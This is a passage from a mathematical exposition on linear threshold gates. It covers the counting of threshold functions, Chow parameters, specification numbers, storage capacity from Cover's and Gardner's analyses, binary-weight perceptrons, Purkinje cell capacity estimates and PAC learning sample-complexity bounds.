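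A random point is more likely to fall in a wide region than a narrow one, so this doesn't show what a typical threshold function needs. Håstad left that question open. Counting gives a lower bound, because integer weights between −W and W allow at most (2W + 1)^n · (2nW + 2) different settings. For 1,024 inputs, all but a tiny fraction of the threshold functions therefore need a weight above 2^1013, which is about n bits, compared with the 3,752 that Håstad's function requires.

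### Chow parameters

A threshold function of n inputs has a much shorter description, the n + 1 Chow parameters that Winder used to index threshold functions. One parameter is the number of input vectors with label 1, and the other n count, for each input, how many of those vectors have that input on. Chow proved in 1961 that these parameters distinguish a threshold function from every other Boolean function. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof.

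Let f be a threshold function with weights w and threshold θ, chosen so that no weighted sum equals θ exactly. Let g be any Boolean function with the same Chow parameters, and consider the sum

Σ (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − θ) · (f(x) − g(x)) over all input vectors x.

Multiplying out the sum gives each weight, and the threshold, times a difference between two Chow parameters. These differences are all 0, so the sum is 0. Where f is 1 and g is 0, both factors of the term are positive, and where f is 0 and g is 1, both are negative. A term is therefore positive wherever f and g differ and 0 wherever they agree. Since the terms sum to 0, f and g agree everywhere.

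The theorem requires f to be a threshold function. XOR and its complement share the Chow parameters (2, 1, 1), because each has two input vectors with label 1, and x₁ and x₂ are each on in exactly one of them.

Chow's theorem also gives an upper bound on T_n without any counting of regions. Each of the n + 1 numbers is at most 2^n, so together they take about n² + n bits. Since each input is on in only half of the cube, n of the numbers are at most 2^(n−1), and a more careful count gives

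T_n ≤ (2^n + 1) · (2^(n−1) + 1)^n,

which is barely more than n² bits. For nine inputs, the bound is 81.05 bits, while the true value is 57.0.

The Chow parameters are compact but hard to use. Computing even the first one from the weights means counting the solutions of a knapsack problem, which is #P-complete (as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check). To recover the function from its Chow parameters, De and colleagues solve a linear program with one unknown for each of the 2^n outputs. The unknowns may take any value from 0 to 1, but the proof above still holds for such a g, so the only solution is f itself. This takes time 2^(O(n)), whereas trying every threshold function would take 2^(Θ(n²)).

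### Examples that single out a function

Labelled inputs can also identify a threshold function f. The specification number of f is the smallest number of labelled inputs needed to rule out every other threshold function when someone who already knows f chooses the inputs.

An input vector is essential for f if changing the label of that vector alone gives another threshold function. Any set of examples that identifies f must include all the essential inputs, because leaving one out would make f indistinguishable from the function with that label changed. Anthony proves that the essential inputs are also enough, using the walls of the region that belongs to f. (A wall, or facet, is a flat boundary piece one dimension smaller than the region.)

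Crossing a wall changes the label of only the input whose hyperplane contains the wall, so that input is essential. Conversely, if two functions differ on only one input, a line segment between their regions crosses only that input's hyperplane, so that hyperplane contains a wall. The essential inputs therefore correspond exactly to the walls. A region is the set of points on the correct side of each of its walls, so the labels of the essential inputs determine the region. The specification number is therefore the number of walls.

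Each region is a cone in n + 1 dimensions that contains no complete line, so it has at least n + 1 walls, and the specification number is at least n + 1. The AND of all n inputs reaches this minimum, with the all-ones vector and the n vectors with a single 0 as its essential inputs. The constant functions have the maximum specification number, 2^n, because a gate can cut off any single corner of the cube, so changing any one label of a constant function gives another threshold function.

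For three inputs, the specification numbers are as follows. They are the same for all functions in a symmetry class.

| Representative | Functions in the class | Specification number |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 2 | 8 |
| x₁ | 6 | 8 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 24 | 6 |
| majority | 8 | 6 |
| x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ | 16 | 4 |
| x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) | 48 | 4 |

Functions that ignore some inputs tend to need more examples, because the examples must rule out every small influence those inputs might have. Functions built by adding one new input at a time with AND or OR, such as x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), need only the minimum number of examples if they use all n inputs. In 1995 Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor conjectured that no other functions do. Lozin and colleagues later found counterexamples, including the four-input function that is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are 1, when x₁ and x₃ are 1, or when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are 1.

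### The average specification number

The average specification number over the 104 functions in the table is 512/104, or about 4.9. In general, we can find the average by counting walls. By symmetry, each of the 2^n hyperplanes is divided by the others into the same number of pieces, r. Each piece is a wall of the two regions it separates, so the average is 2 · 2^n · r/T_n. With two inputs, each plane has six pieces, and the average is 2 · 4 · 6/14 = 24/7, or about 3.4.

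Doliwa, Fan, Simon and Zilles proved that this average is less than twice the VC dimension for any class with more than one member whose functions are all identified by their essential inputs. For the gate, the average is therefore below 2n + 2. Anthony improved the bound to 2n with a theorem of Fukuda, Tamura and Tokuyama about the average number of walls per region in an arrangement of hyperplanes. Xie then proved that the average is within a constant times n^(−98) of 2n as n grows. An average region therefore has about 2n walls, which is the number of facets of an n-dimensional cube.

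For a gate with 100 inputs, about 200 well-chosen examples identify an average function. The cardinal capacity is about 9,476 bits, and 200 labels carry at most 200 bits. The rest of the information is in the choice of inputs, since naming one input vector takes 100 bits. Listing the 200 input vectors with their labels, as an unordered set, takes about 19,000 bits, so describing a function by its essential inputs takes about twice as many bits as necessary.

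### Choosing n corners of the cube

The formula T_n ≈ 2C(2^n − 1, n) leads to a description with almost no waste. As in the proof of the lower bound, we fix the threshold at 1 for the functions that output 0 on the all-zero input, which leaves an n-dimensional space of weights. We call one direction in this space "down", avoiding any direction that puts two points of an intersection at the same height.

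When exactly n hyperplanes cross at a point, 2^n regions meet there, and that point is the lowest point of just one of them. By Xie's count, nearly every choice of n nonzero corners gives such a point, and nearly every region has such a point as its lowest. We can therefore identify nearly every function by n corners, in any order, and one bit for whether to negate the output. This accounts for the capacity of n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits.

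Baldi and Vershynin similarly interpret the n² bits as n examples of n bits each. They describe these examples as the n inputs with label 1 that lie closest to the separating hyperplane. This picture is helpful but does not hold for every function, since AND has only one input with label 1. Identifying any threshold function also takes at least n + 1 labelled examples. The n inputs therefore describe a function only together with the rule that the lowest point of the function's region in weight space is the point where the inputs' hyperplanes meet.

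### Gates with restricted weights

If every weight must be 1 or −1, the capacity falls from about n² bits to about n. Baldi and Vershynin consider gates with a threshold of 0 and an odd number n of inputs, each −1 or 1. They show that all 2^n choices of weights give different functions, so the capacity is exactly n bits.

For any two different choices of weights, we can choose inputs that make the two gates disagree. We set the inputs on which the weights agree so that their contributions cancel, leaving at most 1. We then set the remaining inputs so that their contributions all have the same sign under the first choice and the opposite sign under the second. Because n is odd, these contributions outweigh what is left of the others, so the two gates give different outputs. Unlike with large integer weights, each choice of weights therefore gives a different function, but the gate can never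 store more than n labels.

Allowing any threshold adds only about log₂ n bits. The gate then computes "at least k of n conditions hold", with one condition per input, either that the input is on or that it is off. Including the two constant functions, there are n · 2^n + 2 such functions.

Restricting the weights to be non-negative reduces the capacity much less. Baldi and Vershynin estimate the capacity as about n² − n bits, since fixing the sign of each of the n weights removes one bit. For large n, nearly all the capacity therefore comes from the relative sizes of the weights. For small n, the loss is less than n bits, because a function that ignores an input does not depend on the sign of that input's weight. With three inputs, non-negative weights give 20 of the 104 threshold functions, more than the eighth that would remain if fixing each sign removed a full bit.

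Limited precision has a much larger effect. A gate with 1,000 inputs and 8-bit weights has at most 2^8000 choices of weights, and the threshold adds about 18 bits. Its capacity is therefore at most about 8,018 bits, compared with 991,472 for unrestricted weights. A gate with n inputs needs about n bits per weight to come close to the full capacity.

### Small weights are enough for most inputs

A gate that only approximates a threshold function can use much smaller weights. Servedio proved that for every threshold function f and every ε > 0, some gate with integer weights of at most √n · 2^(Õ(1/ε²)) disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of the cube, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. For fixed ε, weights that grow like √n are enough, although computing f exactly can require weights near n^(n/2).

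The proof treats gates differently depending on how their weights are distributed. If many weights are of similar size, the weighted sum is rarely close to the threshold on a random input. Rounding errors also tend to cancel, so rounding the weights changes few outputs. If the weights, sorted from largest to smallest, instead shrink quickly for long enough, the largest few determine nearly every output and the rest can be dropped.

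Comparing two binary numbers is of the second kind. Comparing only the first ten digits of each number takes 20 inputs and weights of at most 512. The result can be wrong only if the first ten digits agree and the remaining digits of the first number are smaller, which happens for fewer than one in 2,000 pairs.

Servedio also showed that weights must sometimes grow like √n. The example is a gate that outputs the majority of n inputs when an extra input is on and 0 when it is off. The n inputs typically shift the weighted sum by about √n, so the extra input needs a weight of at least that order to override them. Any gate that agrees with this function on 90% of the cube must have a weight of order √n.

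De and colleagues reduced the dependence on ε, showing that the sum of the squared weights need not exceed n · (1/ε)^(O(log²(1/ε))). For a fixed ε, this bounds the average squared weight independently of n, so a suitable code can write all the weights in a number of bits proportional to n.

The roughly 2^(n²) threshold functions therefore fall into at most 2^(cn) groups, where c depends only on ε and any two functions in the same group disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of the cube. For large n, nearly all of the n² bits distinguish between functions in the same group, which give the same output on almost every input.

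These approximations assume that all input vectors are equally likely. If a source produces only pairs of numbers whose first ten digits agree, the gate that compares only those digits gives every pair the same answer and is wrong on nearly half of them.

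## How many arbitrary labels a gate can memorise

A gate can produce nearly all labellings of sets slightly larger than its VC dimension of n + 1, so the VC dimension understates how many labels the gate can usually reproduce. The storage capacity measures this instead, as the number of input vectors, usually per weight, for which a gate can typically reproduce labels chosen by coin toss.

### Two labels per weight

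The counting theorem gives the number of dichotomies of m inputs in general position. Dividing it by 2^m gives the probability that the gate can reproduce random labels:

P(m) = 2^(1−m) · [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n)].

P(m) is also the probability that m − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most n heads. This is certain with n tosses or fewer, so P(m) = 1 for m ≤ n + 1. With 2n + 1 tosses, either at most n are heads or at most n are tails, and the two cases are equally likely, so P(m) is exactly 1/2 at m = 2(n + 1).

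| Inputs per adjustable number, m/(n + 1) | P(m) for n = 9 | P(m) for n = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.99998 |
| 1.8 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.088 |
| 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

For large gates, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* approximates P(m) by ½[1 + erf((2(n + 1) − m)/√(2m))], where erf is the error function. The probability therefore drops from near 1 to near 0 over a range of m of order √n, which is a smaller share of 2n as n grows. It falls from above 90% to below 10% between m = 15 and m = 27 for a gate with nine inputs, and between m = 182 and m = 219 for a gate with 99. A very large gate almost certainly succeeds with fewer than two input vectors per weight and almost certainly fails with more. Each label is one bit, which gives the classical figure of two bits per weight.

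Binary inputs are never in general position at m = 2(n + 1). Of any 2n + 1 binary vectors, at least n + 1 have the same value of x₁, so they lie on one face of the cube, where general position allows only n. P(m) is then only an upper bound. For example, the three-dimensional cube has 8 = 2(n + 1) corners, and a gate can reproduce random labels on all of them with probability 104/256, or about 0.41, instead of 1/2. For random binary inputs, the difference disappears as n grows, and the capacity is still two labels per weight. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) cites a 2003 proof that covers this case.

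### Two bits or n bits per weight

The cardinal capacity averages about n bits per weight, far more than two. Both are correct because they apply to input sets of very different sizes. The table shows the capacity of a gate with 99 inputs (100 adjustable numbers) for several set sizes. The first four rows assume general position.

| Input vectors | Bits in an arbitrary labelling | Capacity on these inputs (bits) | Capacity per adjustable number (bits) |
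|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 462 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,456 | 14.6 |
| 2⁹⁹ (the whole cube) | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 9,284 | 93 |

Up to 200 inputs, the gate can produce at least half of all labellings, so we can choose almost every label freely. With 1,000 inputs it can produce many more labellings, about 2⁴⁶², but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ exist, so the probability that it can produce a random one is about 2⁻⁵³⁸. Specifying one of the achievable labellings takes about 462 bits, but we can't use those bits to store 462 labels of our choice on inputs fixed in advance.

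The capacity of a gate on a set S of inputs is at most 1 + n log₂(e|S|/n) bits. When |S| = 2n, this bound is about 2.4 bits per weight, slightly above the true value of two. Each further doubling of |S| adds one bit per weight, and the bound is close to n bits per weight when S is the whole cube.

### Gardner's calculation

In 1987 and 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner also found the figure of two labels per weight, but she fixed the labels and measured the volume of the weights that reproduce them, instead of counting labellings as Cover had. Her method also works when the gate must keep a margin or when its weights are restricted.

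In this calculation the inputs and labels are 1 or −1, the threshold is 0, and the squares of the n weights add up to n, so the possible weight vectors form a sphere. The stability of an example is its label times the weighted sum, divided by √n. It equals the distance from the input to the separating hyperplane, with a minus sign if the input is on the wrong side. Gardner required each of p random examples to have a stability of at least κ, the margin. The fraction V of the sphere that meets all p requirements shrinks with each new example, and the storage capacity is the value of p/n at which V typically reaches zero.

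The average of V is no help here. With κ = 0, any given weight vector satisfies a random example with probability 1/2, so the average of V is 2^(−p), which never reaches zero. A few unusually easy sets of examples account for most of that average. Gardner therefore averaged log V, which reflects a typical set, using a technique from the physics of disordered materials called the replica method. It starts from the identity

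log V = limit of (V^k − 1)/k as k tends to 0,

and, as Brunel, Hakim and colleagues (2004) set out in the supplement to a study of brain cells, proceeds in three steps:

- For a whole number k, V^k is the probability that k randomly chosen weight vectors ("replicas") all satisfy the examples. Its average over the examples depends on the overlaps between the vectors, where the overlap of w and w′ is (w₁w₁′ + … + wₙwₙ′)/n. For large n, one set of overlaps dominates.
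- Treat the resulting formula as valid for every real k.
- Let k tend to 0.

The second step has no general justification. The first also needs a guess about the dominant overlaps. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, derived Gardner's results without replicas to find out what this guess means. He added one example or one weight to a large system and worked out how the rest responds. He found that replica symmetry amounts to assuming that, among the weight vectors that solve the problem, different weights are only weakly correlated, and so are the stabilities of different examples.

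These assumptions hold for real-valued weights and κ ≥ 0. The solution set is then convex, so it cannot break up into separate clusters. Huang (2024) notes in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* that mathematicians have used this convexity to prove Gardner's formula for every κ ≥ 0.

As the number of examples increases, the surviving weight vectors become more alike and q rises towards 1. At q = 1 the solution set has shrunk to a point, which gives the capacity

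α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, integrated from −κ to infinity,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The integral has a simple meaning. If we choose a weight vector at random, its stability on each example is roughly a standard normal number, and the integral is the average squared amount by which that number falls short of κ. The capacity is therefore the point at which the squared shortfalls of a random gate, added over all the examples, equal the number of weights. With κ = 0, half the examples fall short and the average squared shortfall is 1/2, so α = 2.

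Even a moderate margin greatly reduces the capacity, to 0.96 labels per weight at κ = 0.5, 0.52 at κ = 1 and 0.20 at κ = 2. But the margin also lets the gate tolerate errors in its inputs. If all the weights are 1 or −1, flipping one input changes the weighted sum by 2, so fewer than κ√n/2 flips cannot change the label. With 10,000 inputs and κ = 1, the gate tolerates up to 49 flips.

### Weights of 1 or −1

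When every weight must be 1 or −1, the solutions are isolated corners of a hypercube, so arguments that rely on convexity no longer apply. There are 2^n weight vectors, and each satisfies p random examples with probability 2^(−p), so the expected number of solutions is 2^(n−p). The capacity is therefore at most one label per weight, and its true value is lower, about 0.833.

Gardner and Derrida applied replica symmetry to this case and found a capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27, which exceeds the upper limit of 1. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, traced the error to the assumption that solutions disappear when q reaches 1, as they do on the sphere. The logarithm of the typical number of solutions reaches zero much earlier, at about 0.83 examples per weight, when q is only 0.56. Because the set of weight vectors is finite, the number of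 solutions is a whole number, so there are typically none once the logarithm would fall below zero. Krauth and Mézard then found a solution of the equations in which the replicas fall into groups, with one overlap inside a group and another between groups, and it gave the same capacity of 0.83.

They also gave a rough geometric argument. All 2^n corners of the hypercube lie on Gardner's sphere. If the solution set has no tendency to include or avoid corners, it should stop containing any when its share of the surface falls to about 2^(−n). By Gardner's formula for the volume, this happens at 0.85 examples per weight, where two typical solutions on the sphere have an overlap of only about 0.5. Simulations of the time were consistent with the prediction but not precise; one on small systems gave 0.75 ± 0.05.

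A proof took more than three decades. Bounding the number of solutions by its average gives only an upper bound of 1, because between 0.833 and 1 the average is exponentially large even though a typical set of examples has no solution. According to Huang, the centre of the solution set moves substantially from one set of examples to another, and example sets with an unusual centre dominate the average. Ding and Sun estimated the centre with an iterative algorithm and computed the averages with that estimate held fixed. They proved that the capacity is at least the predicted value, provided that a certain function of one variable is negative except at two points and has the right slope and curvature there. Huang proved the matching upper bound, provided that a certain function of two variables is never positive. The best upper bound without such a condition was 0.847.

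Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, proved both conditions with interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps guaranteed bounds on every number instead of a rounded value. The condition on Huang's function was harder to prove because it covers an entire plane and the function approaches zero slowly in some directions. Shmalo changed coordinates to turn the plane into a bounded region that the computer could check piece by piece. No bound on the function's value can settle its sign near the one point where it is exactly zero, so Shmalo instead proved that an upper bound on the function curves downwards along every ray from that point. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, both for normally distributed inputs and for random inputs of 1 and −1.

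A gate whose weights are all 1 or −1 has one bit per weight and can store 0.833 arbitrary labels per weight. Unlimited precision raises this only to two labels per weight, a factor of 2.4, but it raises the cardinal capacity from about n bits to about n². Precision therefore helps little in storing arbitrary labels, and almost all of its effect is on the gate's behaviour on inputs outside the stored set.

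Suitable weights may exist and still be hard to find. For real-valued weights, Rosenblatt's learning rule finds a solution whenever there is one. When each weight must be 1 or −1, nearly every solution is isolated. Gong and Li (2026) proved this in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* for any fixed positive number of examples per weight. With n weights, all but a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within δn changes of sign, where c and δ are positive constants. They are isolated because about √n of the examples are only just satisfied. Changing one weight shifts every weighted sum a little and has a fair chance of violating each of these examples, so the new weights almost never satisfy them all.

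*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) shows that no algorithm whose output changes only slightly when the examples change slightly can reliably find an isolated solution. This does not rule out learning altogether, because there are also dense groups of solutions, but these make up an exponentially small share of the total by Gong and Li's theorem.

### Purkinje cells

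Brunel and colleagues used Gardner's method to estimate how much a real neuron stores. The Purkinje cell, in the cerebellum, receives about 150,000 inputs from small neurons called granule cells, and theorists have compared it to a linear threshold gate since around 1970. In recordings from slices of rat cerebellum, Brunel and colleagues found that the response to two inputs arriving together averaged 95% of the sum of the separate responses, with a standard deviation of 9%. Inhibition cut each response short, so inputs added up only if they arrived within about two milliseconds of each other. Both results support a model in which the cell sums binary inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

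Granule cells can only excite a Purkinje cell, so the weights in the model cannot be negative. Clopath, Nadal and Brunel (2012) recount in *Storage of Correlated Patterns in Standard and Bistable Purkinje Cell Models* that this restriction halves the storage capacity from two labels per weight to one. For large gates, fixing the signs therefore reduces the storage capacity by about one bit per weight, the same reduction as in the cardinal capacity.

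The replica method also gives the distribution of the weights when the gate is at capacity. With non-negative weights and no margin, half of the weights are exactly zero, and the rest follow the right-hand half of a normal distribution. The zeros arise because learning tends to push many weights below zero, but the constraint stops them there. Requiring a margin increases the share of zeros, which approaches 100% as the margin grows. Brunel and colleagues therefore predicted that most of the connections, or synapses, onto a Purkinje cell are silent (present but without effect), and that among the others, stronger synapses are always rarer than weaker ones. They wrote that their conclusions would be invalid if either prediction failed.

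They compared the theory with 104 connections that Isope and Barbour had measured in rats in 2002. Anatomical studies implied that about half of the granule cells tested should have had a synapse on the Purkinje cell, but the electrodes detected a connection from only about a tenth. This suggests that around 80% of the synapses are silent. Above the detection limit, stronger connections were steadily rarer, as predicted, and the fitted curve matched the measured strengths well.

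The fit put the cell at 97% of its maximum capacity for the fitted margin, with 0.26 stored associations per synapse. That is about 40,000 input patterns with their correct responses, or up to 5 kilobytes. The estimate depends heavily on the share of synapses that went undetected, which nobody had measured directly. Brunel and colleagues repeated the fit for other values.

| Assumed share of undetected synapses | Associations stored per synapse | Share of maximum capacity |
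|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 66% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 83% |
| 70% | 0.31 | 89% |
| 80% | 0.26 | 97% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 99% |

The agreement on silent synapses is also weaker evidence than it looks. The theory requires only that more than half of synapses are silent. The 80% figure was used to fit the margin, so it is not a further test of the theory.

Later modelling has made it harder to infer from a cell's weights how much it stores. Brunel and colleagues had assumed that successive patterns are unrelated, which is unrealistic for a cell that helps to control movement. Clopath and colleagues simulated sequences in which each pattern resembles the one before. The gate could then store more associations, and the number grew without limit as the resemblance approached perfect. The distribution of weights at full capacity did not change, so two cells with the same distribution could hold very different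 numbers of associations.

Silent synapses also do not show that a cell is full. *Energy Efficient Sparse Connectivity from Imbalanced Synaptic Plasticity Rules* (2015) describes a model in which one way of choosing the weights makes about half of them zero at any memory load, and the rest follow half of a normal distribution. A different learning rule for the same task gives a roughly exponential distribution. Ingrosso (2020), in *Optimal learning with excitatory and inhibitory synapses*, also found silent synapses in a model that stores associations between continuously varying signals rather than binary labels.

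Comparing young and adult animals would not be a decisive test, because the theory allows either result. Young animals should have fewer silent synapses if they have simply learned less, but more if they store their few associations with a wider margin. Brunel and colleagues proposed a more direct test, blocking a Purkinje cell's output spikes in a live animal and recording the cell's summed input during movements the animal has learned. If the cell stores associations with a margin, the peaks in that input should fall into two groups, one on each side of the threshold, unless noise is large enough to merge them.

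## Guarantees for learning from random examples

If a threshold function of n variables labels random examples, a gate that fits enough of them will probably also predict the labels of new ones. Counting the threshold functions suggests that the number of examples needed grows like n², while the VC dimension suggests that it grows like n. Fitting coin-toss labels doesn't help a gate predict new ones, because the labels have no pattern.

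Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, defines what it means to learn from random examples. The learner receives m random examples but knows neither the distribution they are drawn from nor the target threshold function that labels them. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a function whose generalisation error is at most ε. The sample complexity is the smallest m for which some learner can do this for every distribution and every target.

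The guarantee must allow for some error because the examples may not include inputs that the source rarely produces. It must also allow for some chance of failure because all m examples may happen to be the same input.

### Counting functions

Suppose a class H has finitely many functions and the learner outputs any member of H that fits all m examples. Call a function bad if its generalisation error is more than ε. A given bad function fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them fits the whole training set is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

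m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For a linear threshold gate, |H| is T_n and ln T_n is about 0.69n², so the bound grows like n². It holds for any learner that picks a gate consistent with its examples.

If we know that every weight of the target is 1 or −1, the number of examples given by the same formula grows only linearly in n. With 1,000 inputs, there are 1,000 · 2^1000 + 2 such functions, and about 14,100 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. With unrestricted weights, the formula gives 13.7 million.

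Adding up the probabilities that each bad function fits the examples gives a loose bound when many of the functions are nearly the same. Two gates that differ on a single corner of the cube almost always both fit the examples or both fail to, but the sum includes both probabilities in full. With real inputs there are infinitely many functions, and the bound is useless.

### A second sample and a swap

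Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the dichotomies of a sample instead of counting functions. Because generalisation error depends on inputs outside the training set, they estimated it on a second, imaginary sample, now usually called a ghost sample.

- **The ghost sample.** Draw m more examples from the same source. A bad function makes more than εm mistakes on them on average. By Chebyshev's inequality, it makes at least εm/2 with probability at least 1/2, provided m ≥ 8/ε. So the probability that some bad function fits the training set is at most twice the probability that some function makes no mistakes on the training set and at least εm/2 on the ghost sample.
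- **The swap.** Pair each training example with a ghost example and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether they change places. This alters no probabilities, since all the examples come from the same source. Now fix the 2m inputs and one dichotomy of them that has r mistakes, where r is at least εm/2. Every mistake must land in the ghost sample. If both members of a pair are mistakes, this is impossible. Otherwise r separate coins must all fall the right way, which has probability 2^(−r).
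- **The count.** Functions that agree on all 2m inputs make the same mistakes there, so we need to add up only the dichotomies. There are at most G(2m) of them, where G is the growth function.

The probability that a bad function fits the training set is therefore at most 2 · G(2m) · 2^(−εm/2). It is no more than δ if

m ≥ (2/ε) · (log₂ G(2m) + log₂(2/δ)).

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, log₂ G(2m) is at most d log₂(2em/d), which grows logarithmically with m. Solving for m gives a bound of order (d/ε) log(1/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ). Since d = n + 1 for the gate, the number of examples grows linearly with n. The argument also works for real inputs. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), identified finite VC dimension as the essential condition for learning from an unknown source.

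### The bounds in numbers

Blumer and colleagues' version requires m to be at least the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). The table compares it with the finite-class bound for ε = δ = 0.05. The last row gives the result of solving the ghost-sample inequality directly, using the gate's exact growth function for real inputs.

| Bound | n = 9 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite class | 851 | 131,400 | 13.7 million |
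| Blumer and colleagues | 12,836 | 129,600 | 1.28 million |
| Ghost sample with exact growth function | 4,208 | 45,100 | 450,000 |

For nine inputs, the finite-class bound is 15 times smaller than the classical VC bound. The classical bound becomes smaller only at 99 inputs. With the exact growth function, the VC argument gives the smaller bound starting at 37 inputs.

The finite-class bound for all 2^512 Boolean functions of nine inputs is 7,158 examples, fewer than the classical VC bound requires for a nine-input threshold gate. The larger class assumes nothing about the target, so its bound applies even to a learner that records the labels it is given and guesses the rest.

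The excess comes partly from applying the VC argument to a cube with only 512 corners, which is too small for the argument to help. The growth function for binary inputs reaches its maximum, T₉, by the time 2m reaches 512, and the ghost-sample inequality requires 2,493 examples. At that size, the inequality counts the same functions as the finite-class bound but requires 2/ε examples per bit instead of (ln 2)/ε, or 2.9 times as many. The rest of the excess comes from replacing the growth function with simpler formulas.

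These numbers of examples are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a larger number doesn't mean that a gate learns more slowly. For large gates, the bound that grows as n is smaller than the one that grows as n², but for gates with a few dozen inputs, the constants determine which is smaller.

### How few examples could be enough

No learner can guarantee success with fewer than order d/ε examples, because the source may produce only inputs from a set that the gate shatters. The all-zero vector and the n vectors with a single 1 form such a set. A hard case is a source that produces each single-1 vector with probability 1/m and the all-zero vector the rest of the time, with labels chosen by coin toss.

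A given single-1 vector is missing from m examples with probability (1 − 1/m)^m, or about 1/e. The labels of the other vectors don't help predict its label, so any learner that hasn't seen it gets it wrong half the time. The average generalisation error is therefore at least about n/(2em), and reducing it to ε takes at least about n/(2eε) examples, or 0.18n/ε.

PAC learning also requires a high probability of success. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that this takes at least on the order of d/ε + (1/ε) log(1/δ) examples for every class. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gives explicit lower bounds of (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) on the sample complexity when ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. The second bound comes from considering a source that rarely produces the one input on which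 two possible targets differ.

With nine inputs and ε = δ = 0.05, the second bound gives 57 examples, far fewer than the 851 that suffice by the finite-class bound. Apart from constants, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log(1/ε).

### Removing the logarithm

Some learners that fit all their examples need the logarithm. Suppose the target is always 0 and the source draws uniformly from k corners of the cube, with k slightly below 1/ε. A gate can cut off any single corner, so a learner may output a gate that is wrong on one unseen corner. Its error is then 1/k, which exceeds ε. To rule this out, the training set must contain all k corners, which takes about k ln k draws, as in the coupon collector problem.

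*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), a companion to Hanneke's paper, relates this effect to the star number. This is the size of the largest set of inputs with a labelling that the class can produce both as it is and after any one label is changed. On the Boolean cube, the gate has a star number of 2^n because a constant function remains a threshold function when its value changes at any one input. This is also why constant functions have the largest specification number. The number of examples needed by the worst learner that fits its examples therefore includes a logarithm of 1/ε until ε is about 2^(−n).

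Maass and Turán wrote in 1992 that, computing time aside, the PAC model gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis that fits the examples over another. The logarithmic factor in the sample bound is a small exception, since several learners avoid it.

Hanneke removed it for every class by taking a majority vote. The proof builds on an idea from Hans Simon about how often two functions are wrong together. Suppose the first has error r, and the second fits m examples that are independent of the first. About rm of those examples fall where the first is wrong. By the ordinary VC bound, the second is then wrong in that area with conditional probability of order (d/(rm)) log(rm/d). Multiplying by r gives the probability that both are wrong, which is of order

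(d/m) · log(rm/d).

The factor r survives only inside the logarithm. If r is already a constant times d/m, the logarithm is a constant too. Hanneke trains the voters on overlapping parts of the data, which a recursive procedure selects, and proves by induction that the error of the vote is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/m. This matches the lower bound except for the constant, so the optimal sample complexity is of order

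(d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that a much simpler vote is also optimal. The method splits the examples into three equal blocks, fits one function to each, and takes the majority vote. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most 10⁷ · (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

For nine inputs and ε = δ = 0.05, that guarantee requires 2.6 billion examples. Its coefficient of d is smaller than the one in Blumer and colleagues' bound only when ε is below about 2^(−1,250,000). The theorem establishes the rate, but its constant is probably a poor guide to how well the vote performs.

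A majority vote of gates also need not be a gate. For two inputs, the majority of OR, NOT-AND and the constant 0 is XOR, because it is 1 exactly when OR and NOT-AND are both 1. Hanneke's result therefore left open whether a learner that must output a single gate can reach the optimal rate.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine outputs the hyperplane that separates the training examples with the largest margin. In n dimensions, at most n + 1 of the examples determine this hyperplane, and deleting any other example does not change it.

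After m random examples, this learner's average error is at most (n + 1)/(m + 1), where n is the number of inputs. To see why, suppose it trains on all but one of m + 1 random examples. If the omitted example is not one of the n + 1 that determine the hyperplane for the full set, the hyperplane is unchanged and labels that example correctly. Each example is equally likely to be omitted, which gives the bound. With 100 inputs, 2,019 examples are enough for an average error of 5%, and by the lower bound any learner needs at least about 368.

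Vapnik and Chervonenkis knew this argument and asked in 1974 whether the machine also achieves the optimal rate with high probability. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) proved that it does, without using a ghost sample.

- Divide the m examples into 2(n + 1) blocks of nearly equal size. Some n + 1 of the blocks contain all the examples that determine the hyperplane.
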